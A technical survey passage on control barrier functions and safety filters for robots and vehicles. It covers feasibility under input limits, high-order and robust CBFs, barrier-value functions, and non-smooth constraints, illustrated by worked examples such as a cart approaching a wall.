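At x = 3 the constraint allows any velocity down to −3, so the filter changes nothing. It first acts when the robot reaches x = 2, after half a unit of time. From then on it replaces −2 with −x, and the position is

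x(t) = 2e^(−(t − 0.5)).

The robot is at 0.74 when it would otherwise have hit the wall, and at 0.02 after 5 units of time, but it never reaches zero.

The filter must also be Lipschitz continuous to meet the theorem's third hypothesis. The correction has size |a|/‖L_g h‖, which can grow without limit as L_g h approaches zero. A closed and bounded safe set always contains a state where L_g h = 0, because h has a maximum in the interior, where its gradient is zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore use > instead of ≥ in the definition of a CBF. This makes a positive wherever L_g h = 0, so the filter makes no correction at those states or near them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a QP that also pursues a control objective has a Lipschitz continuous solution.

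That QP adds a second inequality, based on a Lyapunov function, which makes the system approach its goal. Safety and progress can conflict, for example when a robot's goal lies behind the wall. The designer therefore lets the controller violate the progress inequality with a penalty, while the safety inequality must always hold.

Each additional obstacle adds an inequality. If an obstacle moves, its inequality also includes a term for the change in h over time, as Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) show in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*. If the wall in the example advances at speed w, then h = x − wt and the constraint becomes u ≥ w − h, so a robot at the wall, where h = 0, must retreat at least as fast as the wall advances.

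### How steep should α be?

With α(h) = γh, the filter starts to act at x = 2/γ. For γ = 10, it does nothing until the robot is 0.2 from the wall, so the robot gets there in 1.4 units of time, the same as with no filter. For γ = 0.5, it slows the robot from the start, initially to a speed of 1.5, and the robot takes about 5.4 units of time to reach x = 0.2.

Inside C, a steeper α can only loosen the inequality, but it also makes the filter act more abruptly. When the filter begins to act, the robot's velocity has to change at a rate of 2γ, which is 20 for γ = 10. The model puts no limit on this rate, but a real robot's mass and motor do. Kim describes the choice of α as a trade-off. With a steep α, the robot can approach obstacles quickly, but stopping at the last moment may take more force than it can produce. A shallow α requires less force but can keep the robot from moving near obstacles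 even when this would be safe.

The shape of α also matters. With α(h) = h², the filter doesn't intervene until x = √2, later than with α(h) = h, but the robot then approaches the wall more slowly, with x shrinking like 1/t instead of exponentially. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, tried square-root, linear and quadratic functions in a simulated cruise control and found that the results depended heavily on the choice.

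The controller can also adjust α while it runs. An optimal-decay CBF multiplies α by a coefficient that the QP optimizes together with the input. The coefficient acts like an extra input and gives the controller more ways to satisfy the inequality, but it has no effect on the boundary, where α(h) is zero. *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that the choice of α affects feasibility mainly when inputs are limited. With unlimited inputs and an L_g h that never vanishes, the inequality can be satisfied for every α.

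### When the input does not appear

The cart's distance from the wall, h = p, does not work as a control barrier function because its derivative, ḣ = v, does not contain the input u. L_g h is therefore zero everywhere, and the filter cannot use u to enforce v ≥ −α(p), which fails whenever the cart approaches the wall faster than α(p).

The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears. It is two for the cart, since p̈ = v̇ = u, and for most constraints on the position of a machine whose motors produce forces.

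One remedy is to include the velocity in h. To make one car follow another at a safe distance, Ames and colleagues use h = D − τv, where D is the gap to the car in front, v is the following car's speed and τ is the minimum time gap. Since h contains v, its first derivative ḣ contains the acceleration.

Cohen and colleagues do the same for an upright pendulum that must stay within an angle θ_max of the vertical. They use

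h = θ_max² − θ² − ½(θ̇ + θ)².

If h ≥ 0, the angle is within its limit. With unlimited torque, the input can produce the required ḣ except where L_g h = 0, so only those states need checking. In those states θ̇ = −θ, so the pendulum is swinging back towards the vertical. There L_f h = 2θ², and with α(h) = h, the sum L_f h + α(h) is θ² + θ_max². This is always positive, so h is a CBF.

Finding such a function takes some ingenuity. A high-order CBF starts from the plain constraint and builds up the extra terms one derivative at a time. In Xiao and Belta's construction, the first step for the cart defines

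ψ₁ = ṗ + a₁p = v + a₁p,

where a₁ is a positive constant. As long as ψ₁ ≥ 0, the distance satisfies ṗ ≥ −a₁p and cannot become negative. This is the CBF inequality for h = p, but now it is something the controller has to maintain. The second step treats ψ₁ as a barrier function of its own, with a second constant a₂, and requires ψ̇₁ + a₂ψ₁ ≥ 0. Since ψ̇₁ = u + a₁v, the input now appears, and the condition becomes

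u ≥ −(a₁ + a₂)v − a₁a₂p.

If the cart starts with both p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −a₁p, this condition keeps both inequalities true from then on. A cart at p = 1 with v = −2 satisfies the second inequality only if a₁ is at least 2. A cart at the wall and moving towards it violates that inequality for every a₁.

Suppose that a₁ = a₂ = 1 and the cart starts at p = 2 with v = −1, while its task controller proposes coasting. The filter starts to brake at once, and the cart follows

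p(t) = (2 + t)e^(−t),

which approaches the wall but never reaches it. The braking, te^(−t), rises gently to a peak of 0.37.

This example shows Kim's trade-off. A larger a₁ lets the cart approach faster, but on the line v = −a₁p it has to brake with at least a₁²p, so doubling a₁ quadruples the braking needed at a given distance. This analysis ignores the cart's motor limit, so the real cart cannot stop in time from some states that satisfy both starting conditions.

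Choosing linear functions at each stage, as here, gives an exponential CBF. Ames and colleagues describe using one on a simulated two-legged robot that has to land its feet on stepping stones. This requirement applies only at the end of each step, so no barrier function can enforce it directly. The designers therefore required the swinging foot to stay inside one circle and outside another throughout the step. Any path between the two circles ends on the stone.

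Even with unlimited inputs, the construction can fail where the input's coefficient is zero. Suppose the cart must stay between walls at p = −1 and p = 1, with h = 1 − p². Then ḧ = −2v² − 2pu, and the input disappears again at p = 0. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the high-order condition at that point is 1 − 2v² ≥ 0. A cart that crosses the middle at a speed above about 0.71 violates this condition whatever the input, even though it is as far as possible from both walls. The definition in *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) allows the coefficient to be zero at some states, but the designer then has to check that the inequality holds there without the input term.

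### How does this compare with the viability kernel?

If the set C of a valid CBF lies inside the constraint set, then C is a safe set and the viability kernel contains it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* that in many cases a hand-made CBF gives a set strictly smaller than the kernel, so the system has to avoid some states that are safe.

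In return, a CBF can take far less computation to obtain. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) distinguish the computation needed to construct a safety certificate from that needed to use it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability takes a lot of computation to construct one because it uses a grid. A CBF needs no grid, but it can be hard to find at all for a general nonlinear system. Once either function exists, evaluating it while the system runs takes little computation.

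The value function V can itself be a CBF. Over an infinite horizon and without disturbances, some input always keeps V from decreasing, so V satisfies the CBF inequality for every α wherever it is differentiable. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls V a "natural CBF candidate" for this reason. The safe set defined by V is the whole viability kernel.

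This works for the cart, whose V has no kinks. When the cart is approaching the wall, V = p − v²/2 and V̇ = v(1 − u), so with α(V) = V the filter's constraint is

u ≥ 1 − (p − v²/2)/|v|.

Inside the kernel, the right-hand side never exceeds 1, so the motor can always satisfy the constraint. From p = 2 and v = −1, this filter lets the cart coast to p = 1.5 and then brakes with gradually increasing force. The high-order filter started braking immediately. A filter that acts only on the boundary of the kernel would let the cart coast to p = 0.5 and then brake at full power.

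The new filter fails when the cart is at rest against the wall. There, L_g V = 0 and the inequality holds for every input, including one that drives the cart into the wall. The filter is not continuous at this state, so the theorem does not apply, and V would not meet Cohen and colleagues' stricter definition for the same reason. A cart that starts strictly inside the kernel never reaches this state, because V decays no faster than exponentially.

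### Control barrier-value functions

For most systems, V has kinks. Even where V is smooth, it can make a poor filter if the controller allows only the inputs that are optimal for V. For example, a cart at rest at p = 5 has V = 5, because its smallest margin is the present one, and any movement towards the wall lowers V. A controller that never lets V fall would therefore prevent the cart from approaching the wall at all. Engineers usually avoid this by intervening only when V is close to zero, but the sudden switch makes the motion jerky and the controller sensitive to errors in the computed gradient of V.

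Choi and colleagues build the permitted rate of approach into the value function itself. Their control barrier-value function is

B(τ, x) = max over controllers of the minimum over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ of e^(γs) l(x(s)),

where l is the margin to the failure set and τ is the time for which the system has to stay safe. If there are disturbances, they again try to make the result as small as possible. For γ = 0, B is the ordinary value function V.

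The weight e^(γs) grows with time, the reverse of discounting in reinforcement learning, so a small margin later can count as much as a large one now. If the margin shrinks as e^(−γs), the weighted margin stays constant, and the controller can approach the failure set at that rate without penalty. Because the weight is always positive, it cannot change the sign of a margin. B is therefore non-negative on exactly the same states as V, which preserves the whole safe set.

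The Hamilton-Jacobi equation for B implies that wherever B is differentiable, some allowed input ensures Ḃ ≥ −γB under every allowed disturbance. This is the CBF inequality with α(B) = γB. The safety filter's QP therefore has a solution at every such state, even with limited inputs, provided those limits are linear and the system is linear in the input and the disturbance.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on a system like the cart, with limited acceleration and a disturbance in its velocity. With larger values of γ, the filter let the system come closer to the boundary, and with γ = 0.5 the system reached its target. In a second test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to get past an obstacle. The new filter steered more smoothly than one that switched at the boundary. A filter based on the infinite-horizon V kept the car safe but prevented it from reaching its goal, because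 the car had to be able to stay safe forever. The car did reach its goal with the filter based on B, which only had to guarantee safety up to a deadline.

Computing B on a grid takes as much computation as computing V. The usual definition of a CBF also requires a differentiable function, which excludes functions with kinks. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) extend the definition to include them and show that it then covers exactly the functions that guarantee both controlled invariance and a smooth approach to the boundary. Taking the larger of two such functions at each point gives another, so a designer can combine two safe sets into their union. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses statistical error bounds to apply the method to systems that cannot observe their whole state.

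Neural networks can also replace the grid. Dallas and colleagues trained one to approximate B for a car with eight state variables, then used it to filter the commands of a human driver racing a real car around an oval track. Each correction took about 3 milliseconds to compute. The filter intervened little on the straights, where the car reached 13.5 metres per second, and cut the motor torque before the bends, which the car entered at 9.7 metres per second. It also changed the steering angle by up to 0.6 radians near the edges of the track. The car stayed on the track throughout, but the driver's own steering would have taken it off in one bend, according to a later simulation. In simulated tests, however, the failure rate was still about 8 per cent after the longest training.

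## When does a barrier function's guarantee not apply to the real system?

The theorem behind control barrier functions (CBFs) applies only if the function h is a CBF at every state in the safe set, under the true limits on the inputs. Kim, in a review published in March 2026, argues that many robotics papers never check this. In effect, they assume that a safe controller exists and then conclude that the system is safe.

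Kim reduces the pattern to a deliberately empty theorem: if some controller keeps every trajectory that starts in C inside C, then C is forward invariant under that controller. The proof takes one line because the assumption and the conclusion are the same statement.

The engineer usually takes h from the geometry of the scene, such as the squared distance to an obstacle's centre minus its squared radius, puts it into a quadratic program and cites the theorem. This assumes without proof that h is a valid control barrier function (CBF), and the assumption is hard to see in a paper about CBFs. h is only a candidate until the engineer proves that at every state with h ≥ 0, at least one allowed input satisfies ḣ ≥ −α(h). Where no input does, the program has no solution, the controller is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

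Kim's extreme example is a cart that touches the wall while moving towards it at the speed of light. Its position is p = 0, so it is safe under the candidate h = p.

### Robots that are safe when they stand still

Kim calls a system passively safe if no trajectory leaves the set while the input is zero. A robot whose velocity the controller sets directly is passively safe among fixed obstacles, because it stands still when the input is zero. The same is true of a robot arm in a model that many laboratories use, which assumes that a faster inner controller exactly follows the joint velocities the main controller commands.

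In Kim's simulations, a velocity-controlled robot and a three-jointed arm never collided in 100 random trials per setting, and the filter's program always had a solution. The naive check that looks only one step ahead had the same results, so success on such a system is weak evidence for the CBF. Moving obstacles are a harder test, since they can hit a robot that stands still.

The results were very different for a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s². It used a high-order CBF with equal gains, a₁ = a₂. These are the percentages of trials that ended in a collision, for three of the five top speeds that Kim tried:

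| Gains | 1 m/s | 3 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

In every setting, the program had no solution in at most 8 per cent of the trials, so most collisions happened without that warning. Kim notes that a collision proves a choice of gains invalid, but that finding no collisions in a set of trials is not proof that the gains are valid.

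According to Kim, flawed papers often state their theory for all systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which include machines with inertia, but then report experiments on a velocity-controlled robot. The experiments succeed but do not test the general claim.

### Why the cart's filter can fail

The high-order filter for the cart ignored the motor's limit, |u| ≤ 1. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, it requires

u ≥ −2v − p,

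and its supposed safe set consists of the states with p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −p. The state (2, −2) belongs to this set. There the filter requires u ≥ 4 − 2 = 2, which is twice what the motor can produce, so the program has no solution. Yet the state is in the viability kernel, since full braking stops the cart exactly at the wall.

The filter makes the opposite mistake at (12, −5). The cart needs 12.5 units to stop and has only 12, so it will hit the wall whatever input is applied. But the filter requires only u ≥ 10 − 12 = −2, which every allowed input satisfies, including those that accelerate the cart towards the wall.

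Whether the program has a solution therefore doesn't reliably show whether a state is safe. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of infeasibility. It is intrinsic if the set is not controlled invariant, as in this example, and then no other choice of h or α for the same set can help. It is representational if the set is controlled invariant but the chosen h and α make the inequality too strict somewhere inside it.

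Their example of representational infeasibility is the system ẋ = νx(1 − x²) + xu, with ν > 0 and |u| ≤ ν/4, whose state must stay between −1 and 1. At both ends the drift is zero and the input can push the state inwards, so the set is controlled invariant. With h = 1 − x², the program has no solution at some interior states if α(h) = νh/4, but always has one if α(h) = νh/2.

Lin and colleagues recommend checking the set before adjusting α. They simulated a vehicle with limited acceleration between two walls and doubled the filter's gain when the program first lost its solution. This restored a solution only briefly, and the vehicle still crossed the wall. For the cart at (2, −2), doubling both gains reduces the required braking from 2 to 0. The program then has a solution, but the filter lets the cart coast when only full braking can keep it safe.

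### What the repairs cost

One repair is to claim safety only on a smaller domain. In the cart's supposed safe set, p is at least |v| whenever the cart is approaching the wall, so the required braking, 2|v| − p, is never more than |v|. If the controller also keeps the approach speed at or below 1, the motor can always brake as hard as the filter requires. This limit makes the cart slow because it applies at every distance, even 8 units from the wall, where the cart could safely approach at a speed of 4.

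Input-constrained CBFs remove states from the candidate's set until the inputs can hold the rest. Agrawal and Panagou (2021), in *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*, illustrate the problem with the system ẋ = x + u, where |u| ≤ 1 and x must not exceed 2. At x = 2, even the strongest inward push, u = −1, leaves ẋ = 1, so the state escapes. Their method starts with h = 2 − x and defines a second function,

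b₁(x) = min over allowed u of [ḣ + α₀(h)],

where α₀ is a class-K function that the engineer chooses. If h = 0 and b₁ ≥ 0 at some state, no allowed input can make h fall there. A controller that keeps b₁ non-negative therefore keeps h non-negative too. If the inputs are too weak to protect b₁, the engineer builds b₂ from b₁ in the same way, and so on. Only the last function needs a filter.

With α₀(h) = ah, the condition b₁ ≥ 0 becomes x ≤ (2a − 1)/(a + 1). For a = 1 the set is x ≤ 0.5, and the input can keep the state inside it. For a = 2 it is x ≤ 1, which is the whole viability kernel because the drift is stronger than the input beyond x = 1. For a = 5 it is x ≤ 1.5, which includes states beyond x = 1, so the input cannot always keep the state inside it. A poor choice of α₀ therefore gives either a needlessly small set or an invalid one.

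Agrawal and Panagou tested the method in a simulation of a car following another car, with braking limited to 0.25 g. An ordinary CBF filter started braking at 5.0 seconds, reached the braking limit at 5.9 seconds and then let the car get closer than the required following distance. The new filter started braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the required distance throughout. To check that their function was valid, they used numerical optimisation to look for the state where the condition came closest to failing. This optimisation problem is generally not convex, so a standard solver may miss the worst state.

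Another repair is the optimal-decay CBF, in which the program also optimizes a coefficient ω that multiplies α. In *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that this program has a solution at every state strictly inside the set, even with limited inputs. They attribute infeasibility to an α that is too small, while Kim warns against one that is too steep. Both are right, because a steeper α loosens the inequality now but can require more force later.

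In the cart example, the filter can have a solution even when the cart cannot stop in time. The state (2, −2) is on the boundary v = −p, where ω has no effect, so the filter still requires u ≥ 2. At (3, −2.5), which is inside the set, it requires u ≥ 2.5 − 0.5ω. The motor can satisfy this with ω = 3, but the cart needs 3.125 units of distance to stop and has only 3.

*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* proves forward invariance, but only for unlimited inputs. Even with unlimited inputs, a cart between two walls could violate the high-order condition at the midpoint, because the input drops out of the condition there. The method adds a coefficient, ω, which changes the condition at the midpoint to ω ≥ 2v², so the program can satisfy it by raising ω.

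The remaining option is to compute a valid set first, as control barrier-value functions do on a grid. Backup controllers avoid the grid by simulating a fallback manoeuvre while the system runs. For the cart, it is enough to replace the linear function a₁p in the condition v ≥ −a₁p with √(2p), so that the condition describes the viability kernel. But this works only because the cart's stopping distance has a simple formula.

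### How much control is left at the boundary?

A valid CBF gives only a yes-or-no answer about safety, so a larger value of h does not necessarily mean that a state is safer. In their September 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues prove that a valid CBF can be changed to have any positive values and any gradients at any finite number of states inside the set, and still be a valid CBF for the same set. A learning system rewarded for a larger h may therefore choose a state closer to the boundary.

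They propose a measure, the invariance authority demand, that depends only on the set, the dynamics and the input limits. At each point of the boundary, it is the smallest factor by which one can scale the allowed inputs and still have one that keeps the state from leaving the set. The demand of the whole set is the highest value along its boundary, and the set is controlled invariant exactly when this value is at most 1.

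While the cart is approaching, staying in the set p ≥ v²/(2b) requires braking with at least u = b on the boundary, so the set's demand is b. The viability kernel has b = 1, which takes the motor's full force. The smaller set p ≥ v² has a demand of 0.5, so half the motor's force is enough. The larger set p ≥ v²/4 has a demand of 2, so it would need a motor twice as strong. The constraint set, p ≥ 0, has an infinite demand, because no finite force can stop a moving cart instantly.

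If the demand is above 1, the engineer can use it to work out how much stronger the actuators must be. The engineer can instead shrink the set, using the measure to choose the directions. In an example with two state variables, Lin and colleagues consider an elliptical set where the outward drift is weak horizontally and strong vertically. They keep the set's width and reduce its height.

The number is a limited measure of safety because it describes how hard it is to keep the system from crossing the boundary, but not how far a given state is from it. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that diagnosing infeasibility can be as hard as verifying a CBF, and that different purposes call for different measures.

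### Errors in the model

Spare control matters because models are never exact. The robot on a line with ẋ = u and a wall at x = 0 has a filter that requires u ≥ −x. Suppose a slope makes the robot move towards the wall 0.2 faster than the controller commands. If the task controller keeps pushing towards the wall, the true motion is ẋ = −x − 0.2, and the robot ends up 0.2 beyond the wall.

A robust CBF adds a margin to the inequality. If the filter requires u ≥ −x + 0.2, the robot on the slope approaches the wall without crossing it, but on level ground it stops 0.2 short of the wall.

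Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use the condition

L_f h + L_g h u + α(h) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h‖ + γ₂‖L_g h‖²,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are positive constants. An input error of size d can lower ḣ by at most ‖L_g h‖d. If d never exceeds γ₁, the linear term covers it and the original safe set stays forward invariant. For larger errors, the quadratic term limits the damage, and the state stays in the slightly larger set where

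α(h) ≥ −(d − γ₁)²/(4γ₂).

The engineer can build this filter without a bound on the errors, and needs one only to work out which set the filter protects.

This margin covers errors that act through the input, but errors in the drift need other terms. Nanayakkara and colleagues' guarantee that a CBF satisfies their condition also requires unlimited inputs. A margin uses some of the available control, and on the boundary of the cart's kernel no control is left for it. The set p ≥ v²/1.6, which allowed for gusts of up to 0.2, has a demand of 0.8, so the motor has exactly enough force left to counter the gusts.

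### Errors in the measured state

A controller also has to work from an estimate of the state, x̂, and a CBF inequality that holds at x̂ may fail at the true state. Measurement-robust CBFs require a known bound δ on the distance between the two. They tighten the inequality by δ times the fastest rate at which its terms can change with the state, so that it holds at every state within δ of x̂.

For the robot on the line, this means u ≥ −x̂ + δ. If δ is 0.3 metres, the robot stops when its measured distance from the wall is 0.3 metres, and its true distance is then between 0 and 0.6 metres. In more complicated systems the bound may be so large that no input satisfies the tightened inequality, even though h is a valid CBF.

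*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis at TU Delft (Van Dolderen, 2025), measured how cautious this makes a robot. A simulated square robot, 1 metre wide, had to pass through a series of narrow gaps with an assumed position error of up to 0.3 metres. With the worst-case margin everywhere, it needed 0.97 metres of free space beyond its diagonal of 1.41 metres, and it never reached its goal. Using a smaller error bound in places with good sensor coverage reduced the extra space to 0.45 metres, but the robot still got stuck. It reached the goal only when the filter also used local estimates of how fast the terms change, which reduced the extra space to 0.34 metres.

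That last method ignores the most extreme of these estimates when the robot is stuck near a tight gap, and slows the robot down to compensate. The worst-case proof does not hold then. The robot was velocity-controlled among fixed obstacles, so the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety. The method also stopped working with worse sensors. When van Dolderen raised the maximum standard deviation of the position error from 0.10 to 0.15 metres, the robot needed 0.51 metres of extra space and got stuck again.

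The error bound is also an assumption. Van Dolderen set it at three standard deviations of a normal distribution, which covers 99.7 per cent of errors. The robot took 50 readings a second, so if the errors were independent and the noise was at the assumed level, an error would exceed the bound about every seven seconds.

Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same tension between safety and progress. They simulated a robot in a corridor that had to follow a path weaving beyond the walls, and shifted its readings to make it seem further from danger than it was. An ordinary CBF failed with errors as small as 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, the robot stayed safe with the same error, but it kept close to the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path at all. Very large constants can even reduce robustness to measurement errors, because small changes in the reading cause large changes in the input.

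### After a violation

Any error bound may fail, so the filter's behavior outside the safe set matters. The robot on the slope went only 0.2 beyond the wall because the CBF inequality pushes the state back from outside the set. If the filter instead required only that the robot not drive further out (u ≥ 0), the slope would still carry it away from the set at a speed of 0.2 for as long as the slope lasted.

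The robust CBF of Nanayakkara and colleagues keeps this attraction, while a measurement-robust CBF does not guarantee it. They compared the two on an unstable system with one state variable and a safe set from −1 to 1. The state started at 1.3, just outside the set. Once the measurement error exceeded a threshold, the state grew without limit under the measurement-robust filter but stayed bounded under the robust CBF filter.

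## What difference does the shape of the safe set's boundary make?

The tests so far compare the system's velocity with the gradient of h on the boundary of the safe set. They can fail where the gradient is zero and at corners, where it may not exist. Even when the boundary is smooth, a safety filter can stop a robot permanently.

### When the gradient vanishes

In the earlier example with ẋ = −1 and h = x³, the boundary test passes even though the state immediately leaves the set x ≥ 0. The test would also pass for ẋ = −1,000, because the gradient of h is zero at the boundary, which makes ḣ zero there whatever the velocity.

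Imposing an inequality at every state, and not just on the boundary, does not always help. *Characterizing Safety*, by Konda, Ames and Coogan, shows why with the same example, in which ḣ = −μ(h) at every state, with μ(w) = 3w^(2/3). The usual argument compares h with a solution w of ẇ = −μ(w) that starts at zero. If μ is Lipschitz, the only such solution is w = 0, so h cannot become negative. But 3w^(2/3) is not Lipschitz, because it is infinitely steep at zero, and w = −t³ is also a solution. Since x = −t, h follows this second solution and becomes negative.

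With a suitable μ, the proof no longer needs the gradient condition, so we can prove that a single point or a closed orbit is invariant. Such sets have no interior, so h reaches its maximum on them and its gradient vanishes there. For example, h = −x² describes the set containing only x = 0. Under ẋ = −x, ḣ = 2x² = −2h, and since μ(w) = 2w is Lipschitz, a state that starts at zero stays there.

If the safe set has an interior but the gradient of h is zero on its boundary, the engineer can usually choose a better function, such as h = x instead of x³. Using > instead of ≥ in the CBF inequality also rules out such functions, since both sides are zero where h and its gradient are zero. A function that meets this stricter condition is called a strict CBF.

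### Corners and the tangent cone

Most real safe sets have corners, because several constraints apply at once. Suppose the cart must also never approach the wall faster than 1, so that v ≥ −1 as well as p ≥ v²/2. The two boundaries meet at (0.5, −1), where the gradient of p − v²/2 is (1, 1) and the gradient of v + 1 is (0, 1). The corner therefore has no single normal.

The general form of Nagumo's theorem uses the tangent cone instead of a normal. The tangent cone at a point x of a set contains every velocity w for which the distance from x + sw to the set becomes negligible compared with s as s shrinks to zero. At an interior point it contains all velocities, and on a smooth boundary it is a half-space. It is a quarter of the plane at the corner of a rectangular room, and three quarters at the corner of a square pillar when the set is the area outside the pillar. If only one trajectory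 starts from each state, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when the velocity at each of its points lies in the tangent cone there.

In practice, engineers check one inequality for each active constraint, meaning each constraint whose function is zero at that point. At the cart's corner, the inequalities are v(1 − u) ≥ 0 and u ≥ 0. The first requires u ≥ 1, and full braking satisfies both.

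But the inequalities do not always describe the tangent cone. Suppose a state must stay inside two discs that touch at a single point. The safe set is that point, so a state moving along the common tangent leaves it immediately. Yet both functions have zero rate of change at that moment, so both inequalities hold. Neither gradient is zero, but the two gradients point in opposite directions.

Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, exclude such cases by requiring that every boundary point have a direction in which all the active functions increase. For a single constraint, this means that the gradient is not zero. If the condition holds and the velocity is Lipschitz, the set is forward invariant exactly when no active function is decreasing. The cart's corner meets the condition, since raising v increases both functions.

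### "And" and "or"

A designer can combine several functions into one. The minimum of h₁ and h₂ is non-negative exactly when both are, so it represents "and", the intersection of the two sets. The maximum represents "or", their union. Either combination usually has a kink where h₁ = h₂.

At a kink, the generalised gradient replaces the ordinary one. It contains the limits of the gradients at nearby points, together with all their weighted averages. For h = min(x₁, x₂), the gradient is (1, 0) on one side of the diagonal and (0, 1) on the other. On the diagonal, the generalised gradient is the line segment between these two vectors. The non-smooth CBF condition requires a single input that satisfies the inequality for every vector in the generalised gradient. For a minimum of smooth functions, checking the gradients of the functions that attain the minimum is enough.

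Where two constraints meet at a corner of the safe set, enforcing only one of them is not enough. Suppose a robot with ẋ = u is in the corner of a room, at x₁ = x₂ = 0, and its task controller outputs u = (−1, −1). A filter that enforces only x₁ ≥ 0 changes this to (0, −1), and the robot goes through the wall at x₂ = 0.

*Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (Kamaldar, 2026) therefore enforces every constraint that is close to the minimum. It computes the necessary derivatives quickly using dual numbers, which have the form a + bε with ε² = 0. For example, if h = 1 − x² and the system is at x = 0.5 with velocity 2, x is written as 0.5 + 2ε. Since (0.5 + 2ε)² = 0.25 + 2ε, h = 0.75 − 2ε, so the value of h is 0.75 and its rate of change is −2. This computation takes a fixed multiple of the time needed for h alone, which helps when a regulator requires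 a guaranteed response time.

Safety conditions joined by "or" are harder to handle. For example, a robot avoiding a square pillar with sides at x₁ = ±1 and x₂ = ±1 is safe if x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ −1, x₂ ≥ 1 or x₂ ≤ −1. At the corner (1, 1), a velocity is safe if either of its components is non-negative. If the task controller proposes (−1, −1), the two nearest safe velocities, (0, −1) and (−1, 0), are equally close, so a filter that always picks the nearest one jumps between them when the proposal changes slightly around (−1, −1).

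The set of safe velocities at this corner is not convex, so a quadratic program cannot describe it. A mixed-integer program can choose which constraint to enforce, but Kamaldar points out that its worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of choices. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems through Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Long and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler sufficient condition, which requires the input to satisfy the inequality for every function that attains the maximum. This is safe but stricter than necessary, since at the pillar's corner it forbids the velocity (1, −1) even though that velocity takes the robot away from the pillar.

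### What smoothing costs

Many designers avoid kinks by replacing the minimum with a smooth function that is never larger:

h_τ = −τ ln(e^(−h₁/τ) + … + e^(−h_p/τ)).

Where all p functions are equal, h_τ is lower than the true minimum by τ ln p. In the corner of the room with τ = 1, a robot on the diagonal has to stay at least 0.69 from both walls. If the room is a square with walls at ±1, the smoothed safe set with τ = 1 is empty, because even at the centre h_τ = 1 − ln 4 = −0.39. The set is not empty once τ is below about 0.72, and τ = 0.1 reduces the distance the robot must keep from both walls on the diagonal to 0.07.

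When τ is very small, the filter's input can change almost as abruptly as it would with the true minimum. The gradient of h_τ is a weighted average of the individual gradients, and the weights shift from one wall to the other over a distance of about τ. Kamaldar also warns of numerical errors for small τ.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, smooth both "and" and "or". Their warehouse robots drive along corridors that cross, and only one robot may be in the crossing zone at a time. For every pair, the first robot or the second must therefore be outside. They replace the larger of the two functions with

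(1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + e^(κh₂)) − (ln 2)/κ.

This approximation is exact when the two functions are equal and too low by up to (ln 2)/κ when they differ. It therefore cuts off parts of the true set mainly away from the kink, while the smoothed minimum does so at the kink. In both cases the smoothed set lies inside the true one, but the designer still has to prove that the smoothed set is controlled invariant.

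### When constraints conflict

The union of two controlled invariant sets is always controlled invariant, because the system can stay in whichever set it started in, but their intersection may not be. Suppose the cart must always approach the wall at a speed of at least 1, so v ≤ −1. It can satisfy this constraint forever by coasting, and it can satisfy p ≥ v²/2 alone forever by braking. But a cart that never slows below a speed of 1 eventually hits the wall, so it cannot satisfy both forever, and the viability kernel for the two constraints together is empty.

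At the corner (0.5, −1), the first constraint requires u ≤ 0 and the second requires u ≥ 1, so no input satisfies both, however strong the motor. Kamaldar remarks that the non-smooth CBF condition is equivalent to being able to satisfy each active constraint separately, but this example shows that it is not. With unlimited inputs, each constraint can be satisfied on its own by any margin, yet the best compromise, u = 0.5, violates both by 0.5, so the designer has to check the constraints together.

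### Matrices and infinite families of constraints

Some safe sets have kinks because they are defined by an eigenvalue of a matrix. For example, a group of drones can relay messages to one another as long as their communication network is connected, which is the case when the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing its links is positive. Even if the entries of the matrix change smoothly as the drones move, this eigenvalue can have kinks where it meets another eigenvalue.

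Ong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix Control Barrier Functions*, work with the matrix directly. Their safe set contains the states where a symmetric matrix H(x) is positive semidefinite, which means that zᵀHz ≥ 0 for every vector z. The barrier condition is

Ḣ ⪰ −cH,

where c is a positive constant and A ⪰ B means that A − B is positive semidefinite. For any fixed z, the number zᵀHz then behaves like an ordinary barrier function and falls no faster than e^(−ct). One matrix inequality thus enforces infinitely many ordinary ones. If H is diagonal, its entries are separate barrier functions joined by "and".

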